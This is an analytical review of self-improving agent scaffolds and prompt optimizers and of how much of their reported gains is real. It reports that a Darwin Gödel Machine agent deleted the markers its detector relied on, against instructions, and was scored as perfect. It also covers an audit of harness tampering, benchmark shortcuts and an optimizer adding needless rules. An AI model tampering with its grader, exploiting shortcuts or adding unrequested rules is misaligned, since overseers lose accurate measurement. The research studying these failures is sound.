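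3. Have the parent make this change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the child on 10 coding tasks, then on 50 more if it does well enough. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents get another 140.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children).

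Suppose the archive held three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 3 | 0.125 | 43% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 41% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 16% |

Agent B is almost as likely to be chosen as A, because the search has already tried three variations on A. Even C has a reasonable chance. Weak agents are worth keeping because an edit may improve performance only after later edits build on it. In the lineage that led to DGM's best agent on one benchmark, two agents scored below their parents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, takes this further by judging an agent's potential from the performance of all its descendants.

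### Gains, ablations and transfer

Zhang and colleagues ran DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real issues from Python projects, and Polyglot, which has programming exercises in six languages. They used models that are now long obsolete. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits and solved the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini solved the Polyglot tasks.

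The best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0% for the original agent, on tasks that the search used. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the search tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about the same on both sets, so the smaller gain probably reflects selection bias or overfitting rather than harder tasks.

Some edits improved the tools, for example by letting the agent view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage. Others made the agent attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best solution, which is test-time scaling. None of the baselines gave the original agent the same number of attempts, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from better tools.

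Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot search tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Original agent makes every edit, as in ADAS | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |

When the original agent made all the edits, the search still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 when agents edited themselves. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the editor getting better. Self-editing does seem to have helped, since 51% of the child agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 33% when the editor was fixed. The archive of earlier agents was also essential to the search.

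Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, but this check did not cover the versions without self-editing or without the archive. All versions ran for the same number of iterations, but their budgets differed. A full DGM run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run of either reduced version cost about $10,000.

To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues put other models into the finished scaffolds:

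| Benchmark | Model | Original scaffold (%) | Evolved scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper concludes that the improvements generalize across models on both SWE-bench and Polyglot. The SWE-bench evidence is convincing, but the Claude models' gains on Polyglot are small enough to be noise. Both Claude models had scored more than twice as high as o3-mini with the original Polyglot scaffold, so the search may mostly have fixed problems specific to o3-mini.

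Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the original agent.

### HyperAgents and editing the editor

DGM can improve at self-improvement because its task, coding, is also the skill it needs to edit itself. Getting better at a task like writing poetry wouldn't make it better at editing its own code. DGM can't change the handwritten prompt that has o1 propose improvements.

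*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) addresses both problems by putting a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The meta agent can rewrite the task agent and itself. Its initial instruction is simply to modify any part of the code.

They tested this system, HyperAgents, on two tasks besides coding. One was to predict whether AI conferences had accepted a paper, and the other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median test scores from five runs:

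| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| HyperAgents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| HyperAgents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The initial score of zero on paper decisions is misleading because the agent's answers were in the wrong format. Guessing in the right format would be correct about half the time. The lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not significant on either task, so the main benefit is that nobody had to adapt the agent by hand.

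Another experiment tested whether skill at improving agents carries over to a new task: grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. A fixed meta agent had 50 iterations to improve a task agent that started at zero. The original meta agent made no progress in the median run. Meta agents from the earlier runs, together with their task agents, reached 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100.

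The transferred meta agents had added useful tools for their own work, such as a record of every version's scores and a file of notes. One note recorded that an overcorrection had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of submissions, and the next edit added explicit rejection criteria.

Part of the 0.630 again comes from getting the answer format right. A complete HyperAgents run that started from scratch also reached 0.610 after 200 iterations, not significantly different from the 0.640 for one that started with transferred agents. Earlier experience therefore seems to speed up the search more than it raises the final score. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

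### An agent that defeated its measurement

In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues also used DGM to try to reduce false reports of tool use by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long tasks, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool and made up the output.

To detect imitated tool calls, the scaffold added special markers to its log whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a call. An agent could score up to 2 by using real tools throughout and never imitating a call.

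After 150 iterations, one agent had reached 1.67 with genuine improvements, such as removing invented tool results from the text. Another had reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits without fixing the original problem. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find.

This is reward hacking, as in the optimized prompts described earlier, but here the edit disabled the measurement. Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agent during self-editing, and found that such hacks were more common when the code was visible. Hiding the code did not prevent this hack, because the detector relied on a log that the agent could change.

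### An audit of released runs

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, August 2026) examines the public records of several systems for similar edits. It defines harness tampering as a scaffold change that makes a version look better without improving it, or that violates a requirement such as keeping complete records.

They classify each case on two axes. One is the function that the edit affects: running a version (execution), scoring it (evaluation), choosing which versions to keep (selection), storing results (recording), or passing material to later iterations (propagation). The other is the requirement that it violates:

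| Obligation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it |
| Representational fidelity | Records match what happened |
| Procedural integrity | Computations and decisions follow the set procedure |
| Authorization and access | Actions stay within permitted limits |
| Protected artifacts and state | Protected files and data stay intact |
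| Provenance | Results have the correct source and version |
| Completeness | Nothing required is missing |

For example, an edit that replaces the measured accuracy with 100% just before saving it counts as tampering, because the saved score no longer reflects the measurement. This classification doesn't depend on the model's intent or on whether the edit helped the agent, so a finding of tampering doesn't necessarily mean that a score was inflated.

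Real scaffold changes have no verified labels, so Wang and colleagues built a test for auditors. GPT-5.6 Sol inserted pairs of edits into recorded changes from AFlow, DGM and HyperAgents. Both edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one violated an obligation. An auditor then had to find the tampered edits among everything else in the change:

| Auditor | Tampered edits found (%) | Benign edits flagged (%) | Cost of the test |
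|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7 | 9.3 | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2 | 9.4 | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9 | 6.3 | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8 | 0.2 | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, fine-tuned for auditing | 83.4 | 81.2 | $4 |

Luna was chosen to audit the real runs because it was cheap and fairly accurate, but it was much worse at explaining what was wrong. In 40% of cases it found the tampered edit and named the correct function, and in 46% it found the edit and named the correct obligation.

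| System | Iterations flagged (%) | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent's ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6 | 1.12 | – |
| HyperAgents | 73.6 | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1 | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| AFlow | 18.3 | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column is an average over runs. Wang and colleagues traced each final agent back through its parents and counted the findings still active in it. The ADAS records lacked the information needed to trace agents this way. In DGM and HyperAgents, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present when the runs ended after 80 to 100 iterations.

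A child starts as a copy of its parent, so an edit persists until a later edit removes it, even if it doesn't raise the score. In 15 of 60 runs in *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an optimizer model added a rule to block a type of illegal game move that had never occurred. One model accounted for 11 of the 15 cases. In a loop that only adds code, such a needless rule stays permanently because it has no effect on the score.

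### How far to trust the flagged rates

Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of the benign edits in the test. If a change contains ten benign edits and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 48%.

Three benign edits would give a flagged rate of 18%, AFlow's entire rate. Matching DGM's rate would take about 15 benign edits, HyperAgents' about 20 and ADAS's about 29. A system that changes more code per iteration will therefore have a higher flagged rate even if it never tampers. AFlow makes one change to a workflow at a time, while ADAS writes whole agents, so the differences between systems may partly reflect the size of their changes.

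False positives could also outnumber correct findings. If 5 of 100 edits were tampered with, Luna would find about four of them and wrongly flag six of the other 95. Later agents would also inherit the false positives, which would inflate the counts for the final agents.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is not all false alarms. The benign edits in the test were designed to resemble tampering, so Luna may make fewer mistakes on ordinary code. It also missed a quarter of the tampered edits. Random errors don't fit the pattern in ADAS, where Luna averaged 1.12 findings per iteration. Independent errors at that rate would leave about 31% of iterations without findings, but only 15% had none. Luna could still have repeatedly misread the same harmless pattern, or tended to report one problem per change.

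Manual checks are the best way to settle this. Wang and colleagues had people check part of the test data, and they inspected a sample of Luna's findings from the real runs. The details are in a supplement, and the rates in the paper are not corrected for false flags. They also manually identified real examples of tampering and used them to guide GPT-5.6 Sol in writing the test edits. Some tampering therefore occurred, but 63.1% is the share of DGM iterations that Luna flagged, not the share with confirmed tampering.

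Zhang and colleagues inspected the DGM's logs and edits and found no sign that agents had hard-coded answers, even though the prompt for proposing improvements included the benchmark's private tests. This doesn't contradict the audit, which covers many other problems. For example, 30% of the audit's DGM findings involved recording, and a misleading log doesn't necessarily affect the benchmark score.

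The same caution applies to HyperAgents, where 59% of findings concerned evaluation. Its official evaluator was outside the code that the agents could edit. If that boundary held, the agents' edits couldn't directly change the official scores but could mislead the meta agent that reads the results.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

HyperAgents kept the evaluator, the task data and the model fixed, and in the main experiments it also fixed the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents' code in isolated containers without general internet access and withheld the test tasks until the final evaluation. They note that this prevents direct leaks of the test but doesn't stop an agent from exploiting weaknesses in the training score.

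Protecting the grader also means protecting the records it uses, as the deleted markers showed. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), one model solves tasks and then edits the scaffold it runs on, which starts as 49 lines of code. The model may change any part of the scaffold, but a fixed interface outside it calls the model, executes commands and records the run, so an edit to the scaffold's own logging can't erase the main record.

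The outer program rejects any edit that reaches beyond the scaffold. It also limits how many new lines each iteration can add, from 500 at first to 100 by the fifth iteration. Xu introduced this limit because earlier scaffolds had accumulated rules specific to individual tasks. Smaller changes should also be easier to audit.

The evaluations add reference answers and grading tests to the environment only after the agent has finished. A script then scans the records for suspicious behaviour, other agents check whatever it flags, and confirmed cheating scores zero. Xu reports no confirmed cases. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the final scaffold still scored about 5 points higher than the original on held-out tasks under these restrictions.

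A system can also optimize for security. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) scores scaffolds separately on whether the code they produce works and whether it resists attacks. It freezes the interface the evaluator needs, hides the attacks from the agent while it writes code, and never uses held-out tasks to choose a scaffold. The separate scores make it harder for a search to improve functionality by weakening security unnoticed.

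Hiding the grader may slow the search. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, substantial improvements were less frequent when the model received only an English description of the scoring function instead of its code. As a compromise, Xu's system lets the model read the grader's output and test logs in full after each batch of tasks, but the next batch contains new tasks, so memorized answers are of little use.

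## How much capability the outer loop adds

Reported gains from these methods range from less than 2 to 30 points. The table gives examples from the methods' own papers, in percent or in points out of 100.

| Method | What the loop changes | Feedback | Reported gain | Held-out tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPRO (DSPy) | Instructions and worked examples | Scores | HotpotQA: 36.1 to 46.4 | Yes |
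| TextGrad | Instructions | Written criticism | GSM8K: 72.9 to 81.1 | Yes |
| GEPA | Instructions | Scores and written feedback | Six-task average: 45.2 to 54.9 | Yes |
| Evolutionary merging | Merge recipe | Scores | Japanese mathematics: 30.0 to 52.0 | Yes |
| Meta-Harness | Scaffold code | Code, scores and full traces | Text classification: 40.9 to 48.6 | Yes |
| Meta-Harness | Scaffold code | Code, scores and full traces | TerminalBench-2: 74.7 to 76.4 | No |
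| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Scores and logs of failures | SWE-bench Verified: 20.0 to 50.0 | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Scores and logs of failures | Polyglot: 14.2 to 30.7 | Partly |

Biddulph and Carroll's prompts are not in the table because they optimized deliberately flawed rewards, so a higher score often meant worse work.

An average of these gains would have no clear meaning because the baselines differ. MIPRO, TextGrad and GEPA started from untuned prompts, and the Darwin Gödel Machine started from a simple agent. The merging result is measured against the best source model, and the Meta-Harness results against the best handmade scaffold. The models also differ, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6.

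Combining methods adds less than the sum of their separate gains, since two methods may fix the same weakness. On GSM8K, DSPy's worked examples and TextGrad's instructions each added 8.2 points alone, but using both added only 9.2.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

In October 2026, Ding and colleagues proposed a way to find out where a single gain comes from, which they call Harness-Delta Attribution. Let H₀ be the original scaffold, H₁ the one the search selected, and S a scaffold's score on the search set. The method requires two more versions:

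- **H₀ with extra computation.** The original scaffold gets as much computation per task as H₁ uses. If H₁ makes ten times as many model calls, H₀ might get ten attempts and a majority vote.
- **H₁ without shortcuts.** An AI agent looks through H₁ for anything that exploits a quirk of the benchmark, and disables it with the smallest possible edit.

A person reviews both versions. The gain then splits into three parts:

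T = S(H₀ with extra computation) − S(H₀)

O = S(H₁) − S(H₁ without shortcuts)

G = S(H₁ without shortcuts) − S(H₀ with extra computation)

T is the part that test-time scaling explains, O is detected overfitting, and G is the remainder. The middle terms cancel, so the three always add up to the full gain, S(H₁) − S(H₀).

Meta-Harness wrote a scaffold that let a small Qwen model solve 13 more of 48 SWE-bench tasks than it did with the original scaffold. The new scaffold warned the model whenever a patch was large, with limits based on the tasks used in the search, where most correct fixes were short. Disabling this warning reduced the gain by three tasks. The new scaffold also made 1.44 times as many model calls, and the original scaffold solved three more tasks when given one more attempt. That leaves seven tasks attributable to other improvements, such as a warning when an edit has not changed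 any file.

O is a lower bound on overfitting, because the audit may miss some shortcuts. G is an upper bound on the improvement that could carry over to other tasks, because it still includes gains from any missed shortcuts. T is not a bound and depends on how the extra attempts are combined. In the example, the original scaffold got credit if any of its attempts passed. A user without tests couldn't always pick a passing attempt, so for such a user T may be too high and G too low.

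Distinguishing a shortcut from useful knowledge is also partly a matter of judgement. Ding and colleagues count a table of likely places for household objects as overfitting, although mugs are often near the coffee machine in real kitchens too.

### Where the gains came from in 25 settings

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of a search method, a benchmark and an executor model. Sixteen used Meta-Harness and six used SkillOpt, which edits only the agent's instruction document. The other three used AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering), which edits prompts, tools and memory. The 11 executors ranged from a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.8.

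Four of the 25 gains were not statistically significant. In the other 21 settings, detected overfitting explained an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%, which leaves at most 32% for improvements that could generalize. The averages differ greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Settings | Significant gains | Detected overfitting (%) | Extra computation (%) | Remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
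| ALFWorld (simulated household) | 6 | 6 | 89 | 0 | 11 |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 7 | 83 | 7 | 10 |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 90 |

The 54% therefore depends on the choice of benchmarks. ALFWorld and LiveMath, which are easy to exploit, account for 13 of the 21 settings. Weighting each benchmark equally would lower the share for overfitting to 44% and raise the share for extra computation to 22%.

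On **ALFWorld**, even a good held-out score can mislead. The 503-line program that scored 100% on the search set without ever calling its 0.8-billion-parameter executor model also scored 93.3% on 120 new games, many of which involved a room or task type absent from the search set. Ding and colleagues suggest that the optimizer model, Claude Opus 4.8, used prior knowledge of this popular benchmark to write rules for situations the search never tested. The program does play ALFWorld well, but the executor contributed nothing, and the rules could fail if the task wording changed slightly.

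In many **LiveMath** questions, one option is that another answer is correct but a stronger result can be proved. This option appears in 21 of the 35 search questions and 53 of the 124 test questions, and is always the right choice. All three search methods found the pattern. With the Meta-Harness scaffold, the smallest Qwen model answered all 53 of those test questions correctly but only 31% of the others. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 49 points on the search set with AHE, and the audit attributed the whole gain to this shortcut.

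CREATE rewards long lists of varied, valid answers, so more model calls directly raise the score. Meta-Harness gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a scaffold that makes 20 calls per item. With equal computation, the original scaffold achieved 49% of the tuned scaffold's gain. With Qwen3.6-35B, the original scaffold scored higher than the tuned one when both had equal computation. The part of the gain not explained by computation was therefore negative, but the published percentages are capped at 0 and 100.

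On SWE-bench, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 16 more search tasks with its new scaffold, and 94% of this gain remained after both deductions. The scaffold detects when the software can't parse the model's commands, a problem that could arise in any coding task.

But a large remainder doesn't guarantee that a gain will hold on new tasks. For two other Qwen models, the whole gain on SWE-bench was unexplained, yet both did worse with the new scaffold than with the original on 50 held-out tasks. They had gained only four and six tasks during the search, and the significance test doesn't correct for choosing the best of many candidates. The method has no term for luck, so the remainder can include it.

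Outside ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search gain in 13 of 15 settings. It was less than half the search gain in eight settings and negative in four. Choosing the Meta-Harness scaffold by its score on a separate validation set raised the average held-out score by about 8 points on ALFWorld and SWE-bench. On LiveMath, this added less than 1 point because the validation questions contained the same shortcut.

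### Search compared with repeated attempts

Instead of searching for a better scaffold, a developer can spend the same computation on more attempts at each task. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang and colleagues compared the two on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Every method had a budget of five attempts per task. One search used AHE to develop a single scaffold for all tasks, while another revised the scaffold separately for each task. The table averages the results for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini:

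| Method | No tests available (%) | Tests available, pass@1 (%) | Tests available, pass@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| One tuned scaffold for all tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Scaffold revised for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Having the model choose among its own parallel attempts without tests was a simple method, and it had the best average score. The single tuned scaffold did slightly worse than no tuning. On GPT-5.4, it lowered the score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

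When tests were available, they guided the revisions and selected the final answers. Parallel sampling's 82.0% is therefore the share of tasks on which at least one of five attempts passed. Wang and colleagues list it as pass@1, but a user could only get this result with access to the tests. The tuned scaffold's 69.7% comes from single attempts, so it is fairer to compare the pass@5 scores, which are 79.0% for the tuned scaffold and 82.0% for parallel sampling. The tuned scaffold still scores lower, but the gap is 3.0 points instead of 12.3.

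A scaffold can also be reused on many later tasks, whereas parallel sampling costs five times as much on every task. To measure the benefit of reuse, Wang and colleagues ran the search on 45 tasks, chose a scaffold using 10 more, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the search. With so few test tasks, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. The search lasted only five rounds, but a ten-round search with Opus 4.6 did no better on the held-out tasks.

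The edits were sensible. For example, they added instructions to copy fragile files before changing them, and they stopped the agent from finishing before it had produced the required output. When the loop revised the scaffold for one task at a time, it mostly recorded facts about each task, such as which version of a program to install. This saved time on tasks the agent could already solve but did little for the hardest ones.

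The same researchers found the opposite on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, where revising the full scaffold during each game raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra by about 80%. The agents also completed more levels. Opus 4.8 averaged 6.2 levels per game instead of 4.5, out of about 7.3.

The new scaffold helped mostly through tools that the agent wrote for itself. Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 per game and ran them 132 times. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra misjudged the size of the symbols on the screen. When it could revise only its notes, it made 1,415 moves without getting past the second level. When it could also write tools to compare pixels, it cleared that level in 32 moves and won the game in 256.

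These games are well suited to a search because their rules are new, they give constant feedback, and a single tool can be useful many times within one game. On Terminal-Bench, a command line and a basic prompt are already enough for most of the tasks the models can solve.

The comparison on ARC-AGI-3 limited each agent to 2,000 game moves but did not limit the computation behind each move, so some of the gain may come from test-time scaling. The gains were smaller on EdgeBench, a different set of games in which each agent had 12 hours. Opus 4.8 improved from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4 from 45.9 to 49.8. Neither experiment included parallel sampling.

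### One model in different handmade scaffolds

A search can gain more when the scaffold it replaces is poor, and some evaluations suggest that handmade scaffolds vary widely in quality. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in a scaffold designed for coding and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5's score also fell, from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 percentage points.

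*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on 39 tasks that require an agent to reproduce the results of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold. But Claude Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent, scoring 100% there and 92.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

GPT-5.4 often failed in CORE-Agent because it abandoned the original code and then tried to read the answer off an image of a graph. Across all agents, fixing the cause of an error in the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for rewriting the code from scratch.

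The results in Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, look very different. This benchmark contains 642 software tasks that remained after engineers had repaired or removed many faulty ones. Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three scaffolds:

| Tasks solved (%) | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
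| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

They then split the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. The task explained 32%, the model 2.7%, and the scaffold 0.3%. Another 0.4% came from particular pairings of model and scaffold, and the remaining 65% from variation between runs on the same task.

Part of the apparent conflict comes from comparing percentage points with shares of variance. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so even a large difference in average scores explains little of the variance in outcomes. If two scaffolds solve 45% and 55% of tasks, the variance between scaffolds is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the total variance of single attempts is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The 10-point gap therefore explains only 1% of the variance. Sonnet 4.5's 34-point gap would explain about 12%.

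The units don't explain everything, because the model still mattered about nine times as much as the scaffold in Dan and colleagues' data. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the reverse in their own experiment with three models, three scaffolds and 100 SWE-bench tasks:

| Tasks solved (%) | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
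| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance in a model's average scores across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance in a scaffold's average scores across models. The same calculation with the SWE-Bench Pro V2 scores gives a ratio of about 0.2.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of models and scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose models with similar coding scores and included a minimal scaffold that doesn't retry failed steps or check the result. Dan and colleagues compared three established scaffolds, and one of their models, Inkling, was clearly weaker than the others. A ratio like this describes only the systems compared and doesn't measure how much scaffolds matter in general.

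SWE-Bench Pro V2 also left little room for improvement, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 96% of tasks in nearly every scaffold. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 32 in OpenCode but only 21 in Pi, a gap of 22 percentage points. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in all three scaffolds, so harder tasks don't always reveal a difference between scaffolds. A good scaffold may still save money, since Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

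The very large gaps seem to come mainly from scaffolds poorly suited to a particular model. Replacing such a scaffold can help a lot, but a developer can often find a better one by trying two or three existing scaffolds, without running a search.

### Do better models need less help?

Zhang and colleagues argue that better models won't make scaffolds less important. A model receives only the input the scaffold gives it and keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold always determines what the model can detect and correct. This is a good reason to think agents will always need a scaffold, but it doesn't show that one competent scaffold will remain much better than another.

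*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into a model's weights. A scaffold that supplies these skills should then add less capability. However, a stronger model may make better use of a complicated tool.

Experiments have found both gains and losses from changing the scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions for general-purpose assistants. In one analysis, the third scaffold multiplied the reference model's odds of success by about 3.6 compared with the first, but it cut Claude Haiku's odds by more than half. When a different selection of the data was analyzed, the reference model's gain from that scaffold was not significant.

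*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reviews the study on GAIA and several others. The study had predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold, but the most capable model gained the most from it on the harder questions. Hu and colleagues compared ten models and found that more capable models benefited less from a better scaffold when fixing a reported bug, but more when doing open-ended work in a code repository.

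Wang and Huang tested five scaffolds on 18 tasks with small models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. With models this small, whether the agent produced any output often depended on the scaffold. The agent produced none of the required files in 127 of 357 runs, and the share of such runs ranged from 6% to 69% across scaffolds. Of those 127 runs, 85 ended without an error.

Wang and Huang's own scaffold had the fewest empty runs, and it had the highest average score with every model. They had designed it to check the work before accepting a claim that the work was finished, but turning those checks off made no significant difference. A much simpler rule that blocked repeated actions raised the smallest model's score by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and Huang could not tell whether the scaffold matters more or less as models grow, because some scores were close to zero and others close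 to the maximum.

Results for tuned scaffolds are also mixed. On SWE-bench, two smaller Qwen models gained 27 and 33 points on the search set with Meta-Harness, while AHE found no improvement for Claude Opus 4.8. But on ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.8 gained 34 points and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra gained 17. Better models need less help with familiar tasks, but they can gain more from a scaffold when a task requires new tools.

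### How tuned prompts change rankings

Tuning prompts helps some models more than others, so it can change which one looks best. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* using HELM, a framework that normally gives every model the same prompt. They tested six models, now obsolete, on seven benchmarks. The optimizers used only training data, and the scores come from separate test questions.

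With the best of five prompting methods, the models scored an average of 6 points higher than with HELM's standard prompt, and their ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with the standard prompt. With each model's best prompt, the 13-point gap disappeared, and Claude scored 35.3% to o3 Mini's 34.7%, a difference too small to mean much.

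Most of this improvement didn't require a search. DSPy's basic prompt scored an average of 61.4%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised this to 66.2%, and DSPy's optimizers reached only 66.3%. o3 Mini, the one model that already reasoned before answering, gained 2.3 points in total, while the smallest model gained 12.6. Tuning with too little data could lower scores. On one benchmark, MIPROv2 had only 70 questions for training and validation, and its prompt reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score from 64.7% to 56.5%.

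*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) tuned prompts separately for each of five models from 2024 and used Kendall's tau to compare the models' rankings before and after tuning. Tau is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair switches. It averaged 0.23 over eight datasets with TextGrad and 0.36 over three with MIPRO, so about six or seven of the ten pairs kept their order. But each optimization was run only once, and noise alone can reorder models with similar scores.

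Tuning only one model's prompt makes a comparison unfair. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines this problem for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their default prompts was enough to change the ranking. A developer could do this without intending to cheat, by reporting the prompt that worked best during development.

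To choose a model for a product, a developer should tune the prompt for each candidate with the same budget and compare the results on held-out tasks. The winner is the best combination of model and prompt for that product, but its model may not be the best for other uses.

### What to expect from a search

For single questions, the likely gain depends on whether the model already reasons before it answers. Older models gained 5 to 13 points in Aali and colleagues' tests, mostly from an instruction to reason step by step. A current reasoning model will probably gain only a few points, unless the original prompt leaves out necessary information, such as a format rule or the meaning of a label.

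The outer loop is more likely to add capability when a program has to find information before it can answer. GEPA's 20-point gain on HotpotQA came partly from better search queries, which can retrieve information that extra attempts with the old queries might never have found. Merging can produce a similar gain when two models with the same base each have part of the required skill, such as Japanese in one and mathematics in the other.

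On familiar coding tasks, a strong model in a good scaffold may gain nothing that carries over to new tasks. If reliable tests are available, the same computation is better used for several attempts at each task. Gains can be much larger, sometimes tens of points, for small models and badly matched scaffolds, because a simple fix can prevent the same failure on many tasks. But the model must be able to use the fix, and the weakest models sometimes gain nothing.

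Strong models gain most in unfamiliar environments that give frequent feedback and let them reuse their own tools. The evidence comes from agents that each adapted to one game at a time, so developers will probably have to repeat the search for each new environment.

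## How safety behaviour changes while the weights stay fixed

A new prompt or scaffold can change both how well a model does useful work and how it handles harmful requests. Most published safety scores come from questions sent directly to the model, but many people use the same model inside an agent. A safety result for (M, H₀) may not hold for (M, H₁), even though the model M is the same.

A safety score can fall between the two for three reasons. The search that produced H₁ may have traded safety for a higher task score. The new prompts, memories or tools may weaken behaviour that the model learned in training, whether or not a search chose them. Or the scaffold may have changed what the test measures while the model is as safe as before. A developer would need to score safety during the search in the first case, change what the model sees in the second, and fix the test in the third.

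### When the measurement changes

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models of February 2026 on the same questions in four ways:

- **Direct:** the model answers in a single call.
- **ReAct:** the model can reason and use simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
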